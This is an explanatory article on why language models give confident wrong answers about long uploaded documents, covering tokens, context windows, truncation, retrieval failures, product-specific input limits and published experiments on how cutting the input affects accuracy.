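# Why language models give confident wrong answers about long documents, and what cutting the input does to reliability

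## What has to go right for an answer about a long document to be correct?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, lists answering questions about supplied documents among the most common uses of LLMs in companies. A lawyer uploads a contract, or a nurse uploads a set of hospital records, then types a question and gets a reply in a few seconds. Many of these replies are right, but others, in the same confident tone, give a wrong figure or cite a rule that isn't in the file.

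Such errors are usually called hallucinations. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes a hallucination as a response that "looks right but is incorrect". This describes how the answer appears to the reader but doesn't identify where the error arose. For an answer to be correct, software has to extract the text from the file and give the model the relevant part. The model then has to find the passage and draw the right conclusion from it. The remedy depends on which step failed. For example, a better search won't help if the model had the right page and misread it.

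### Tokens and the context window

Software splits text into tokens before a model processes it. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is four (fl, ug, el, horn). For English text, OpenAI suggests estimating about four characters or three-quarters of a word per token. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at 60 to 80 words. These conversions are rough, and the same text can yield different counts in different models.

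The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines it as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. An uploaded document therefore shares the window with the question, the product's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the answer. Some models also write hidden reasoning before they reply, which takes up room. Users see little of this. Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that a product may insert saved notes and other material before the user's first message.

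OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* equates 128,000 tokens with "roughly 200 pages of text", or 640 tokens (about 480 words) a page. At that rate, the one-million-token window of several current Claude models holds about 1,560 pages. These page counts are estimates, because a page of dense tables can contain far more tokens than a page of dialogue.

### Stored knowledge and supplied text

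A model can draw on two sources for an answer. One is the knowledge stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic describes this knowledge as a side effect of learning to predict text. The other source is the text in the model's context window when it answers. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls these parametric and contextual knowledge, respectively, and calls a contradiction between them a context-memory conflict. For example, if parliament amended a statute after the model's training, the supplied text would contain the new rule while the weights still held the old one.

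A model usually hasn't been trained on a private contract, so it has no memorized facts that conflict with the text. But it has been trained on many other contracts, and it can fill a gap with what such contracts tend to contain. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from company accounts. The model was asked for the total liabilities of a firm named Artistic Creations at the end of 2019, which the documents did not contain. It took $150 million, subtracted an acquisition, a financing round and an investment, added the cost of a restructuring, and reported $85 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the result does not measure the firm's liabilities.

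### From upload to answer

First, a program extracts the text from the PDF or Word document, and the model never receives what the program misses. ChatGPT Enterprise, for instance, ignores pictures embedded in files other than PDFs, so a price list pasted into a Word document as an image is lost. Extraction can also keep the words but lose their arrangement. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) describes a guidebook with a list of place names numbered 14 to 26. Asked how many names the list held, the model correctly answered 13 when the extraction program had kept the rows as a table. When two other programs had flattened the table into running text, it answered 26 both times, which is the number on the last item.

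If the extracted text is too long for the space available, the product can drop part of it, which is called truncation. (Roig also uses the word for answers that break off at a length limit, but here it always refers to the input.) Or the product can split the document into chunks and give the model only those that a search selects, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Barnett and colleagues describe the usual procedure. A program converts each chunk and the question into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning in compressed form, and the system returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Some products combine the two methods. For example, OpenAI places text from the beginning of a long file directly in the window and leaves the rest to a search index.

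Search by similarity can miss the chunk that holds the answer if that chunk doesn't name the subject of the question. Leung and colleagues give the example of a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The answer was in a chunk about the Pacific, where 60 per cent of the world's typhoons form. That chunk referred to "the country" and never named the Philippines, so the search ranked it low and the model did not receive it.

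Finally, the product combines its instructions, the selected text and the user's question into a prompt, and the model generates an answer from it. In a simple system the model has access only to the text in the prompt, not the whole file, though some products let it search again.

### A contract with its fee in two places

Suppose a hospital group has hired a software supplier for ten years. The contract, including its schedules and annexes, is 300,000 tokens long, or about 470 pages. Clause 12, on page 6, sets a termination fee of $2 million if the hospital group leaves early. Annex F, on page 455, reduces the fee to 40 per cent of that amount from the start of the fourth year. The hospital group is now in its fifth year and wants to know what leaving would cost.

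The correct answer is $800,000. Finding it requires both passages, which are nearly 290,000 tokens apart. A million-token window can hold the whole file. A 128,000-token window leaves out at least 270 pages, so the user depends on the product's search to retrieve Annex F.

### Four points of failure

Barnett and colleagues list seven possible failures, drawn from three systems they built, and Leung and colleagues list sixteen, grouped by the stage that causes them. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* distinguishes failures in how evidence is represented, how it is selected and how the system reasons about it. For someone checking an answer, four cases cover most failures.

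| What went wrong | Question | Reply on the screen | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex F never reached the model | What does it cost to leave in year five? | "The termination fee is $2 million, as set out in clause 12." | $800,000 |
| Annex F reached the model, which did not use it | What does it cost to leave in year five? | "The termination fee is $2 million, as set out in clause 12." | $800,000 |
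| The model used both passages and reasoned wrongly | What does it cost to leave in year five? | "The fee is $1.2 million: $2 million under clause 12, less 40 per cent under Annex F." | $800,000 |
| The contract has no such term | What interest applies if the termination fee is paid late? | "Late payment of the termination fee carries interest at 8 per cent a year." | The contract sets no interest on a late fee |

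Any of the earlier stages can keep Annex F from the model. Truncation may have removed it along with everything else after the opening pages. If the annex is a scan, the extraction program may have found no text in it. The search may have missed it because it mentions "the amount in clause 12" but never uses the word "termination".

Even when the annex is in the input, the model may still not use it. Barnett and colleagues call this failure "not extracted" and associate it with context that contains too much noise or contradictory information. The contract has both, with hundreds of irrelevant pages between two conflicting statements about one fee. The user can't tell this failure from a missing annex, because the reply is the same.

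The model that gave the $1.2 million reply found everything it needed but confused "falls to 40 per cent" with "falls by 40 per cent". Another reasoning error is mixing up who did what. Leung and colleagues quote a reply to a question about the sentences of two defendants. The reply correctly gave one defendant's sentence as four years in prison, but for the other it gave 30 days to appeal instead of his five-year sentence.

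Improving how the text reaches the model cannot supply the interest rate, because the text doesn't contain one. Sometimes the invented answer is a denial. In the same collection of errors, a model was asked how much a company named Green Fields had raised in December 2018, and it replied that the company had raised nothing. The documents didn't say how much the company had raised, and the model treated the missing information as evidence that the amount was zero.

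### Grounding, omission, fabrication and abstention

Grounding means answering correctly from facts in the supplied document. "$800,000, from clause 12 and Annex F" is a grounded answer, but a correct figure that the model happened to guess would not be. If the model received only the first 200 pages, "$2 million" is consistent with all the text it was given and still wrong about the contract. A checker will catch that error by comparing the answer with the whole file, but not by comparing it with only the supplied text.

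An answer with an omission is otherwise correct but leaves out part of what the document contains. In a case described by Leung and colleagues, the question was what sentences M. Cooper and Y. Nelson received, and the reply gave only Cooper's four years. The search had not returned the passage with Nelson's sentence. A model can also leave out information it was given, so an omission alone doesn't show which stage failed.

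Fabrication means giving a specific answer when the supplied document contains none, as with the 8 per cent interest. Roig tests for it with questions about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer must be invented. Leung and colleagues call this an abstention failure, but use "fabricated content" for made-up details in reply to a question whose answer is in the document. Their example is a history of Parkinson's disease for a patient who had been generally healthy before his present symptoms began. Anyone comparing fabrication rates from two studies has to check which kind of error each study counted.

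Abstention means saying that the answer is unknown or is not in the text, as in "The contract sets no interest on a late termination fee." Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, define the term more broadly, as any refusal to answer, including refusals on safety grounds. They score abstention from 0 for a plain answer to 1 for a full refusal, with intermediate scores for replies that decline to answer but then offer a guess. One of their reasons for abstaining is insufficient context, which means that the supplied text does not contain enough to answer the question.

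A model can also be wrong to abstain. When Leung and colleagues asked which platform a travel firm had introduced in April 2019, the model replied that the text did not specify it. The document named the platform in a sentence just outside the chunk the model received. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* calls for counting such false abstentions together with unsupported answers, because a system that becomes more willing to answer may produce fewer false abstentions but more unsupported answers.

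### Why the wording gives no warning

All four replies in the table are grammatical, specific and calm. The model generates them all the same way, one token after another, and it writes just as smoothly about a fee when the relevant annex is missing as when it is there. (The reason replies so seldom mention a gap lies in how developers train and score models.) A reader therefore can't tell from a reply's fluency which pages the model had or what it did with them.

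Asking for sources helps in some cases. OpenAI offers a sample instruction that has the model give a section number, a section title and the exact text behind each answer, and reply "No information found" if the document has nothing on the point. A user who looked up the supposed interest clause would find that it does not exist, and one who reread Annex F would catch the mistake about the 40 per cent. The same check would not reveal the error in the $2 million reply, because clause 12 is real, is on page 6, and would be quoted accurately. To find that error, the user would have to know that Annex F exists, or at least that the model had not read as far as page 455.

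## How much of a long document reaches the model?

A model can apply Annex F only if the software passes page 455 to it. Whether it does depends on the product, the subscription plan and, if the model runs on the user's own computer, that computer's memory.

### Ways of fitting a text to a limit

The simplest method is head truncation, which keeps the beginning of a document and drops the rest. Suppose a program has room for 110,000 tokens, the figure OpenAI gives for uploaded text in ChatGPT Enterprise. Head truncation would keep the contract's first 171 pages, so the model would get clause 12 without the annex that changes it.

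Software can also cut the beginning of a long input and keep the end. A setting in LangChain, a library for building LLM applications, removes tokens from the start of a prompt that is too long. This makes sense in a conversation, where the newest message contains the question. With the contract, the model would receive everything from page 297 onwards. That text would include the statement that the fee falls to 40 per cent of the amount in clause 12, but not the amount itself.

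One way to shorten a document is to keep both ends and cut the middle. In *FirstPass*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict, from a scientific paper and its peer reviews, whether the paper would go to a third round of review. When an input exceeded the length limit, they filled 55 per cent of the space from the beginning and 45 per cent from the end, with a marker at the cut. This kept what they considered the most informative parts, the paper at the beginning and the latest exchange with the reviewers at the end. They report that this worked better in preliminary tests than cutting at only one end, but they give no figures. The same split would keep the contract's first 94 pages and last 77, which happen to include both passages about the fee, but it would drop an amendment on page 200.

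All these methods cut text by position, regardless of the question. Cohere, which sells access to language models, describes an alternative in *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* Its software splits the documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and drops the least relevant until the rest fit. Chunking and retrieval instead starts with nothing and adds the best matches.

Retrieval can involve truncation too, because the model that turns chunks into embeddings has its own length limit. For one such model, LangChain offers the settings START, END and NONE. The default, NONE, raises an error if a text is too long. If a developer chose START or END to cut the text instead, the index would represent only part of the chunk, and retrieval might miss the chunk when a question is about the part that was cut.

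Some limits count pages instead of tokens. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (Ak, Mohta and colleagues, 2026) describes one. (A VLM, or vision-language model, can process page images as well as text.) The study used the Claude API, which other programs use to send requests to Claude. For the models in the study, which had 200,000-token windows, the API accepted at most 100 PDF pages and 32 megabytes per request.

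An agent is a model that can call software tools and use the results to decide what to do next, which lets it avoid loading the whole file. Ak and colleagues built one that starts with a catalogue of the document's sections, tables and figures. It can then search the text, open chosen pages or request a single table. It could make up to eight tool calls per question, and the median on one set of 1,082 questions was two. With the contract, such an agent could open clause 12, search for other mentions of that clause and open Annex F. It could also stop at clause 12, because that page appears to answer the question.

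| Method, with room for 110,000 tokens | What the model receives | Clause 12 (page 6) | Annex F (page 455) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the head | Pages 1–171 | Yes | No |
| Keep the tail | Pages 297–469 | No | Yes |
| Keep head and tail, 55:45 | Pages 1–94 and 392–469 | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the first 100 pages | Pages 1–100 | Yes | No |
| Chunking and retrieval | The chunks that best match the question | Probably | Only if the search finds it |
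| Agent | The pages it opens | Probably | Only if it keeps looking |

### The 110,000-token rule in ChatGPT Enterprise

In June 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT Enterprise places up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text directly in a 128,000-token context window. That leaves 18,000 tokens for everything else, including the instructions, the retrieved chunks and the answer. ChatGPT includes a single file in full if it is under the limit. For a longer file, it includes the first 110,000 tokens and leaves the rest to the search index. The model therefore receives the first 37 per cent of the contract directly, up to about page 172.

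When there are several files, the product divides the same 110,000 tokens among them. It first splits 55,000 tokens evenly, then splits the other 55,000 in proportion to how much of each file remains. For files of 40,000, 80,000 and 200,000 tokens, a total of 265,000 tokens remains after the first step, and the final allocations are as follows.

| Length of file | First step | Second step | Total in view | Share of the file |
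|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 18,333 | 4,497 | 22,830 | 57% |
| 80,000 | 18,333 | 12,799 | 31,132 | 39% |
| 200,000 | 18,333 | 37,704 | 56,038 | 28% |

Even the shortest file loses 43 per cent of its text, although it would fit whole if the user uploaded it alone. A file is safe from cutting only if it is no longer than its share in the first step, which is about 18,300 tokens, or 29 pages, when there are three files. OpenAI doesn't specify which part of each file it includes when the user uploads several.

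Page count is a poor guide to whether a file fits. OpenAI's tests suggest that about 350 pages of mixed text and images fill the 110,000 tokens, roughly twice as many pages as its estimate for plain text implies.

The rule may also have changed. OpenAI warned in June that the details could change without notice, and its later help page, *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, doesn't mention the 110,000-token figure. That page allows up to 2 million tokens per text file, about 18 times the June figure, so a successful upload doesn't mean that the model has the whole file in its context window.

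Window sizes have also changed. In June, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* page listed Enterprise windows of 128,000 tokens for GPT-5.5 Instant and 196,000 for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The September version no longer lists sizes. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan* (2026), which cites OpenAI's plan comparison, lists September windows for the faster models of 27,000 tokens on the free plan, 54,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Enterprise. If those figures are right, a free user's window holds at most about 42 pages, including the answer.

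### Why one search suits a fact but not a summary

The model can access the part of the contract after page 172 only through search. It writes a search phrase based on the user's prompt, and the index returns passages that match the phrase's keywords or meaning. According to OpenAI, GPT-series models search once per prompt, while o-series reasoning models typically search two or three times and can adjust each search based on the previous results.

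A single search works well for a question like OpenAI's example, "What is the HR policy for early retirement?" The topic is explicit in the question, the policy probably uses the same words, and one or two chunks contain the whole answer.

A request to summarise the contract names no topic, so the search has no particular passage to match, and a good summary needs material from the whole file. The model would have the first 172 pages in full and a few scattered passages from the other 300, so its summary would probably give too much weight to the early pages. OpenAI acknowledges that the product can do poorly at summarising very large documents or comparing several of them. For a file of many hundreds of pages, the company suggests summarising smaller parts separately and then asking for a summary of the summaries.

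The question about the termination fee needs two passages, clause 12 and Annex F, even though it looks factual. A search for "early termination fee" may miss Annex F. A model that read clause 12 and then searched for "clause 12" would have a better chance of finding it.

Retrieval scores can hide this problem. Ak and colleagues counted a search as successful if at least one of the five pages it returned contained evidence for the answer. A search that returned clause 12 but missed Annex F would therefore count as a success. On one test set, their search methods succeeded for 74 to 94 per cent of the answerable questions.

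### Errors, notices and silent truncation

Some software returns an error instead of cutting the input. Cohere's system, which never drops the last few messages of a conversation, does this when those messages don't fit. The developer then knows the model hasn't answered from a partial text.

Other software gives notice when it cuts the text. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *The server cleared a prefix of the conversation*, users of a coding tool report seeing that message when a conversation grew too long. The notice can also go only to the model, like the marker that Singh and colleagues inserted. In *Content truncated*, a user on the forum of Groq, a company that hosts models for developers, reports that long transcripts were cut short before they reached the model, with a marker at the end. The model could mention the cut, but a user who sees only its reply has to rely on it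 to do so.

Some software truncates a document silently, without notifying the user or the model. The best-documented example is Ollama, a program that runs language models on a user's own computer. Ollama's *Context length* lists default windows that depend on the graphics card's memory, with about 4,000 tokens below 24 gibibytes, 32,000 from 24 to 48, and 256,000 above that. Ollama's *FAQ* gives a single default of 4,096 tokens, which matches only the smallest of these. Users can raise the limit, but on a card with less than 24 gibibytes the default holds about six pages, or 1.4 per cent of the contract.

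Ollama's programming documentation lists an option to truncate a chat's history when the prompt is too long, but doesn't give its default setting. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of a course for developers, reports that Ollama removes the oldest messages until the rest fit, without reporting an error. According to a comment in an older version of Ollama's source code, the program always keeps the latest message and the system messages, which hold the standing instructions. Under that rule, if a user pasted a document early in a chat and asked about it several messages later, the model could receive the question without any of the document.

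In a 2025 GitHub discussion, *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*, a user posted a server log showing that Ollama had cut a prompt from 4,339 tokens to 4,096. The user had set a limit of 8,192 in RAGFlow, a separate program that sent the prompts, but the setting apparently never reached Ollama. The user blamed hallucinations on the lost instructions. This log contained a warning, but FAUN.dev reports that the default log contains none. Someone typing questions into a chat window wouldn't see the log.

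| Product | Limit | What happens to longer input | Notice of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise, June 2026 | 110,000 tokens of uploaded text | The beginning stays in view and the rest goes only to a search index | A public help page gives the rule but mentions no message in the chat |
| Ollama on a computer with a smaller graphics card | About 4,000 tokens by default | The oldest messages go first | At most a line in the server log |
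| Claude API, models with 200,000-token windows | 100 PDF pages and 32 megabytes | Page images shrink, and beyond a further limit the request fails | A failed request returns no answer, but only token counts reveal the shrinking |
| Cohere's chat API, automatic setting | The model's window | The least relevant chunks go first | An error if the latest messages don't fit |

Forum posts are weaker evidence of a product's limits. Users complain that an assistant reads only "the first 5 pages" of a file, but its answers could also miss later pages because a search failed or because the model received those pages and didn't use them.

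### Sending the whole PDF

Sending the complete file may not avoid these cuts. Ak and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, on 2,325 questions about documents of 51 to 149 pages. They compared the raw PDF with images of every page, extracted text, five pages selected by a search, and their own agent.

The API's citations setting determines what the model receives from a raw PDF. With citations on, as in these tests, the API supplied an image of each page along with its text. With citations off, it supplied only the text, which used about a seventh of the tokens but left the model unable to interpret charts or layout. The version with images averaged 150,000 tokens per question, compared with about 7,500 for five selected pages.

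Accuracy on raw PDFs fell from 0.574 for documents of 50–75 pages to 0.148 for documents of 125–150 pages. Much of this fall came from requests that the API did not complete, which Ak and colleagues scored as zero. These rose from 8 to 68 per cent of requests. Among completed requests, accuracy fell from 0.624 to 0.467.

These figures suggest that failed requests explain roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of the fall in overall accuracy. If only the failure rate had risen, and completed requests had stayed as accurate as before, overall accuracy would have dropped to 0.32 × 0.624, or 0.20, which is 88 per cent of the fall. If only the accuracy of completed requests had dropped, overall accuracy would have been 0.92 × 0.467, or 0.43, and the extra failures would account for the remaining 66 per cent of the fall.

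When a request fails, the user gets no answer, which is a different problem from the confident $2 million reply. The drop from 0.624 to 0.467 is more relevant to wrong answers, but that comparison is imperfect because the long documents that got through may have been unusual. For instance, their files may have been smaller.

Raw-PDF accuracy also fell much less on a second test set, from 0.542 on documents of 11–50 pages to 0.479 on documents of 101–200 pages. Ak and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to how few files in that set exceeded the API's limits, though the longer group had only 14 documents.

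Accuracy changed little with document length for most of the other methods. Between the shortest and longest groups in the first test set, Sonnet's accuracy went from 0.593 to 0.553 with extracted text, from 0.643 to 0.629 with five pages chosen by one of the image-based searches, and from 0.657 to 0.663 when it worked as an agent.

Sonnet with images of every page was an exception, scoring 0.444 on documents of under 100 pages and 0.204 on longer ones. For the longer documents, the software packed several pages into each image to stay within the API's limit, and the average page shrank from about 914 tokens to 60. Every page reached the model, but much of the small text was probably illegible, which a check for missing pages would not reveal.

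Ak and colleagues tried to avoid the shrinking by splitting the longer documents into parts of at most 100 pages, asking the question about each part and combining the answers. This scored 0.193, no better than before. They conclude that most of the decline comes from the number of page images rather than the cap. But Qwen3.5-9B, which they ran on their own hardware without the cap, received every page as an image and its score fell only from 0.598 to 0.559, so length alone can't explain Sonnet's decline. They also cite the splitting test as evidence about raw PDFs, but the test used page images, so it doesn't show whether splitting would help with PDFs that the API had rejected for their size.

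Ak and colleagues advise against sending raw PDFs longer than about 80 pages and recommend selecting pages by search or using an agent instead. They based that advice on questions with short, specific answers and didn't test summaries, for which five pages out of 150 would rarely be enough.

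## What is lost when only the opening pages are read?

A cut produces a wrong answer when the missing pages held the passage that the question needs and the model answers anyway. Four quantities determine how often a user gets a wrong answer:

wrong-answer share = c·w + (1 − c)·u·(1 − g)

Here c is the chance that the cut kept the needed passage, and w is the model's error rate when it has that passage. When the passage is missing, u is the rate at which the model guesses instead of abstaining, and g is the chance that a guess is right. The product c·w is the rate of errors made with the passage, and the rest of the formula is the rate of wrong guesses made without it.

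In the example contract, 110,000 tokens hold the first 37 per cent of the text, so c would be 0.37 if answers were equally likely to lie anywhere. If, purely for illustration, w is 0.05, u is 0.5 and g is 0.1, the model answers 1.9 per cent of all questions wrongly with the passage in view (0.37 × 0.05) and 28.4 per cent wrongly without it (0.63 × 0.5 × 0.9), for a total of about 30 per cent. If the model answered only 5 per cent of the questions whose passage was missing, the total would be about 5 per cent.

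| What the model reads, and how often it guesses | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole contract | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| The first 37 per cent, answering half the time when the passage is missing | 38% | 30% | 32% |
| The first 37 per cent, answering 5 per cent of the time when the passage is missing | 35% | 5% | 60% |

(The table assumes that the model never abstains when it has the passage.)

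Abstention removes most of the wrong answers but adds no right ones. The cautious model gets slightly fewer right because it gives up some lucky guesses, but the user knows which 60 per cent of the questions still need an answer. Raising the share of right answers to 95 per cent would require giving the model more of the contract.

The wrong-answer share can also be misleading on its own. The cautious model with a cut contract gets 4.7 per cent wrong before rounding, less than the 5 per cent for a model with the whole text. Truncation raises the wrong-answer share only when u·(1 − g) exceeds w, so a model that almost always abstains can lose most of a document without making more errors.

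For a question that needs two passages, c is the chance that the cut kept both. If the passages were placed independently and at random, that chance would be 0.37 × 0.37, or about 14 per cent. Distance between passages also seems to make questions harder in other ways. *DocScope* (2026), a test of question answering about long documents, found that accuracy tended to fall as the pages with the evidence were further apart.

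### Where answers lie in different kinds of text

Some parts of a document are more likely than others to contain the answer. News reporters usually put the main event in the first paragraph and add details in decreasing order of importance. A scientific abstract gives the main result before the body of the paper. For questions about the main point, c can be close to 1 even if the cut removes most of the text.

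Encyclopedia articles also open with a summary. *A Study on Efficiency, Accuracy and Document Structure for Answer Sentence Selection* (2020) examined WikiQA and Natural Questions, two sets of questions about Wikipedia text. A program that always picked the first sentence would have found the answer about 46 per cent of the time. The pattern was weaker in SQuAD because its annotators read a paragraph and then wrote questions about every part of it. Even so, *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found that answers in a later version of SQuAD tended to appear near the beginning of the passages, though a substantial number appeared further on.

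Part of this pattern can come from the length of the texts. *Where is the answer?* (2024) points out that some documents have only one sentence. If a collection includes very short documents, answers will be concentrated in opening sentences, even if people ask about every sentence equally often. Such a collection is a poor guide to where the answers are in a 470-page contract.

Nello (2026), in *ItColBERT*, examined 650,885 Italian Wikipedia articles, each with a question generated from one passage. The median article had about 1,033 tokens. Keeping only the first 512 tokens, about half of a typical article, would remove the entire source passage for 30.7 per cent of the questions. Keeping the first 1,024 would still remove it for 14.2 per cent.

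Contracts often define terms and set out the main duties first, then leave prices, exceptions and amendments to schedules and annexes. Company accounts put the headline figures before the notes that qualify them. A court judgment tends to set out the facts and arguments before the order, and a medical record kept in date order has its newest entry at the end. Individual documents vary, but these conventions give little reason to expect the answer to be in the opening pages.

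Research on legal text supports parts of this account. *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (Kulkarni, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) describes documents with nested sections and long footnotes, in which one answer can span several pages. *Domain-specific Information Retrieval* (Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury, 2026), a survey of specialist search, notes that case-law documents are long and that only part of each is relevant to a given query.

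*Reading a Legal Question Word by Word* (2026) measures this indirectly, using 168 Vietnamese answers to legal questions. It used embeddings to compare each headline with its answer as the answer grew eight words at a time. The match was closest 63–75 per cent of the way through for yes-or-no questions and 51–71 per cent for questions about a penalty. Both types of answer end with a conclusion that gives the verdict or the fine. For requests for a document template, which the answer names in its first lines, the match was closest at only 14–27 per cent. So the best place to cut can differ even among texts from one source.

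Some of these answers addressed several questions, usually in order. The parts that most closely matched the first two questions were typically separated by 35–54 per cent of the text's length, so a cut in the middle could leave a complete answer to one question and nothing on the next.

Someone with a collection of similar contracts could use them to estimate c. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that divides each document into 100 equal segments and counts, for each question, how often the known answer falls in each segment. The share of answers in the first 37 segments would estimate c for a cut at 37 per cent. The method assumes that clauses keep the same relative position as documents grow, which would not hold if an annex were added after signature.

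### What experiments with truncated input found

Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested Laya, a small model that picks one of several given answers to a question about a text. Laya is an encoder, meaning it reads the text and scores the options without writing anything. It reads at most 512 tokens, including the question and the options, and its software drops the end of any longer text.

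Khan and T took short texts with known labels, such as customer comments labelled positive, negative or neutral, and placed them inside unrelated office notices. From 80 such texts they made 1,120 documents, each 1,000 or 1,800 tokens long, with the evidence in one of seven positions. They compared several ways of fitting each document into Laya's window.

| What Laya received | Correct answers |
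|---|---|
| The beginning | 28% |
| The end | 32% |
| A quarter of the space from the beginning, the rest from the end | 33% |
| Half from the beginning, half from the end | 34% |
| The sentences that shared the most distinctive words with the question and options | 32% |
| Every part in turn, in overlapping windows of 312 tokens, keeping the most confident answer | 40% |
| The whole document, with the window raised to 2,048 tokens | 33% |

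Picking an option at random would be right 27.0 per cent of the time, and always giving each question's most common label would be right 35.6 per cent. (Khan and T calculated both figures on the larger set of 177 texts that they used in other tests.) Keeping only the beginning was therefore about as good as guessing, and only the overlapping windows did better than always giving the most common label. That method needed six to eleven passes through the model per document.

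These results don't settle which end of a document to keep. The standard version of Laya handled unrelated text badly even when given the whole document, scoring 33 per cent, so it had little accuracy to lose from a cut.

A version that Khan and T trained on long documents shows the loss more clearly. With a 512-token window, its accuracy was 75 per cent when the evidence began at token 400 and 28 per cent when it began at token 500, just outside the window. Accuracy averaged about 70 per cent over five positions inside the window and 28 per cent over five outside it. Laya can't abstain, so u is 1. With c = 0.5, w = 0.30 and g = 0.28, the formula gives a wrong-answer share of 51 per cent, which matches the overall result. The test documents were artificial and resembled the training material, so the 70 per cent may not hold for real files.

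Laya's confidence barely indicated whether the cut had removed the evidence. The standard version's average confidence was 0.57 with or without the evidence. The version trained on long documents averaged 0.87 with it and 0.82 without it. If a developer had accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, that version would still have answered 59 per cent of the questions whose evidence was missing, and 65 per cent of those answers would have been wrong.

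The software marks each request whose text it has shortened, and it never missed one. But in two-thirds of the marked requests, the evidence was still in the text that remained. The mark can't show whether the missing part mattered, so it is a reason to read the document again with a larger window.

Truncation can also keep a search system from finding the right document. Nello's ItColBERT is an Italian search model that reads only the first 512 tokens of each document. In a test with 200 queries and 10,000 documents, every document exceeded that limit and the median length was 2,666 tokens, so the model encoded only 20.2 per cent of the collection's tokens. Nello then split each document into chunks of 2,000 characters, with an overlap of 200, and ranked each document by its best chunk.

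Chunking raised the model's nDCG@10 from 0.4008 to 0.4610 without any change to the model itself. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The test used only 200 queries, so the size of the gain is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.010 to 0.110). Chunking also took nearly seven times as long and used about six times as much memory. With chunking in use, training the model to read 1,024 tokens instead of 512 brought no clear further benefit.

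In the same test, the model given only the opening fifth of the text reached 87 per cent of the score it got with chunks from the whole document. The documents came from Wikipedia, where the opening usually makes the subject clear. A search engine only needs to recognise the right document, which requires less information than answering a question about a detail in it.

In *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026) tested larger, commercial models on complete PDFs. They ran two Gemini 3.1 models and two GPT-5.4 models on MMLongBench-Doc, a set of 1,091 questions about 135 reports, papers and manuals. Each model received either page images or extracted text. Provider limits capped each request at 50 page images, but the text was always complete.

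On documents of up to 50 pages, accuracy averaged 65.6 per cent with images and 57.1 per cent with text. Beyond the cap, accuracy with images fell to about 42 per cent on documents of 100–150 pages and about 39 per cent on longer ones, while accuracy with text stayed near 58 per cent. Because accuracy with text held steady, it is unlikely that the longer documents simply had harder questions, although their questions may have depended less on charts and layout.

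Adding the longer documents lowered each model's overall accuracy with images by 3.7 to 5.8 points. Those documents accounted for 293 of the 1,091 questions, so accuracy on them must have been about 14 to 21 points lower than on the rest. When the models received the full text alongside the capped images, the same calculation gives a gap of about 4 to 7 points. A product that can't send every page as an image can therefore avoid much of the loss by also sending all the text.

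Even the 39 per cent may make the truncated input look better than it is. In the whole set, 22.5 per cent of the questions have no answer in the document, and the models could reply "Not Answerable". A model that gave this reply only because it had too few pages would still get credit on those questions.

### When a later page reverses an earlier one

The formula treats the needed passage as either present or missing, but for the termination fee, part of it is present and part is missing. A model with the first 171 pages has clause 12 but not Annex F, so $2 million looks like a complete answer. For this question, u is probably close to 1 and g close to 0, even in a model that reliably abstains when it finds nothing on a subject.

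Here a partial text can do more harm than no text. A model that had not seen clause 12 might reply that the contract does not mention a termination fee, and the user would look further. Having the clause lets it give a precise figure and an accurate quotation. A model that received only the end of the contract could more easily notice the gap, because Annex F refers to an amount in a clause that isn't there. Clause 12 does not mention the annex. If it had begun with "Subject to Annex F", a careful model could have warned the user.

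The harm also depends on when the question is asked. In the second year of the contract, $2 million would have been the correct answer, and the cut would have made no difference. The same answer became wrong when the fourth year began.

Giving a model only the opening pages is especially risky when new material is added to the end of a file. If a company appends each amendment to the original contract, the model sees the oldest terms and misses the ones in force.

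Khan and T tested a simpler kind of conflict. They joined two texts with different labels, such as a positive and a negative comment, and separated them with 900 tokens of office notices. When Laya's window held only the earlier text, 84 per cent of its answers matched that text and 9 per cent happened to match the later one. When the window held both, 71 per cent matched the earlier text and 28 per cent matched the later one. Cutting the later text therefore reduced the share of answers that matched it by about two-thirds.

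Neither comment amended the other, so neither answer was wrong in the way that $2 million is wrong. The 71 per cent is still relevant to the contract because it shows that a model can favour an earlier statement even when it can read the later one. Distance also made a difference, as 68 per cent of the answers followed the later comment when the two were adjacent. However, there were only 80 pairs, and in a similar test about hardware faults the later text had the advantage at every distance as long as Laya could read it.

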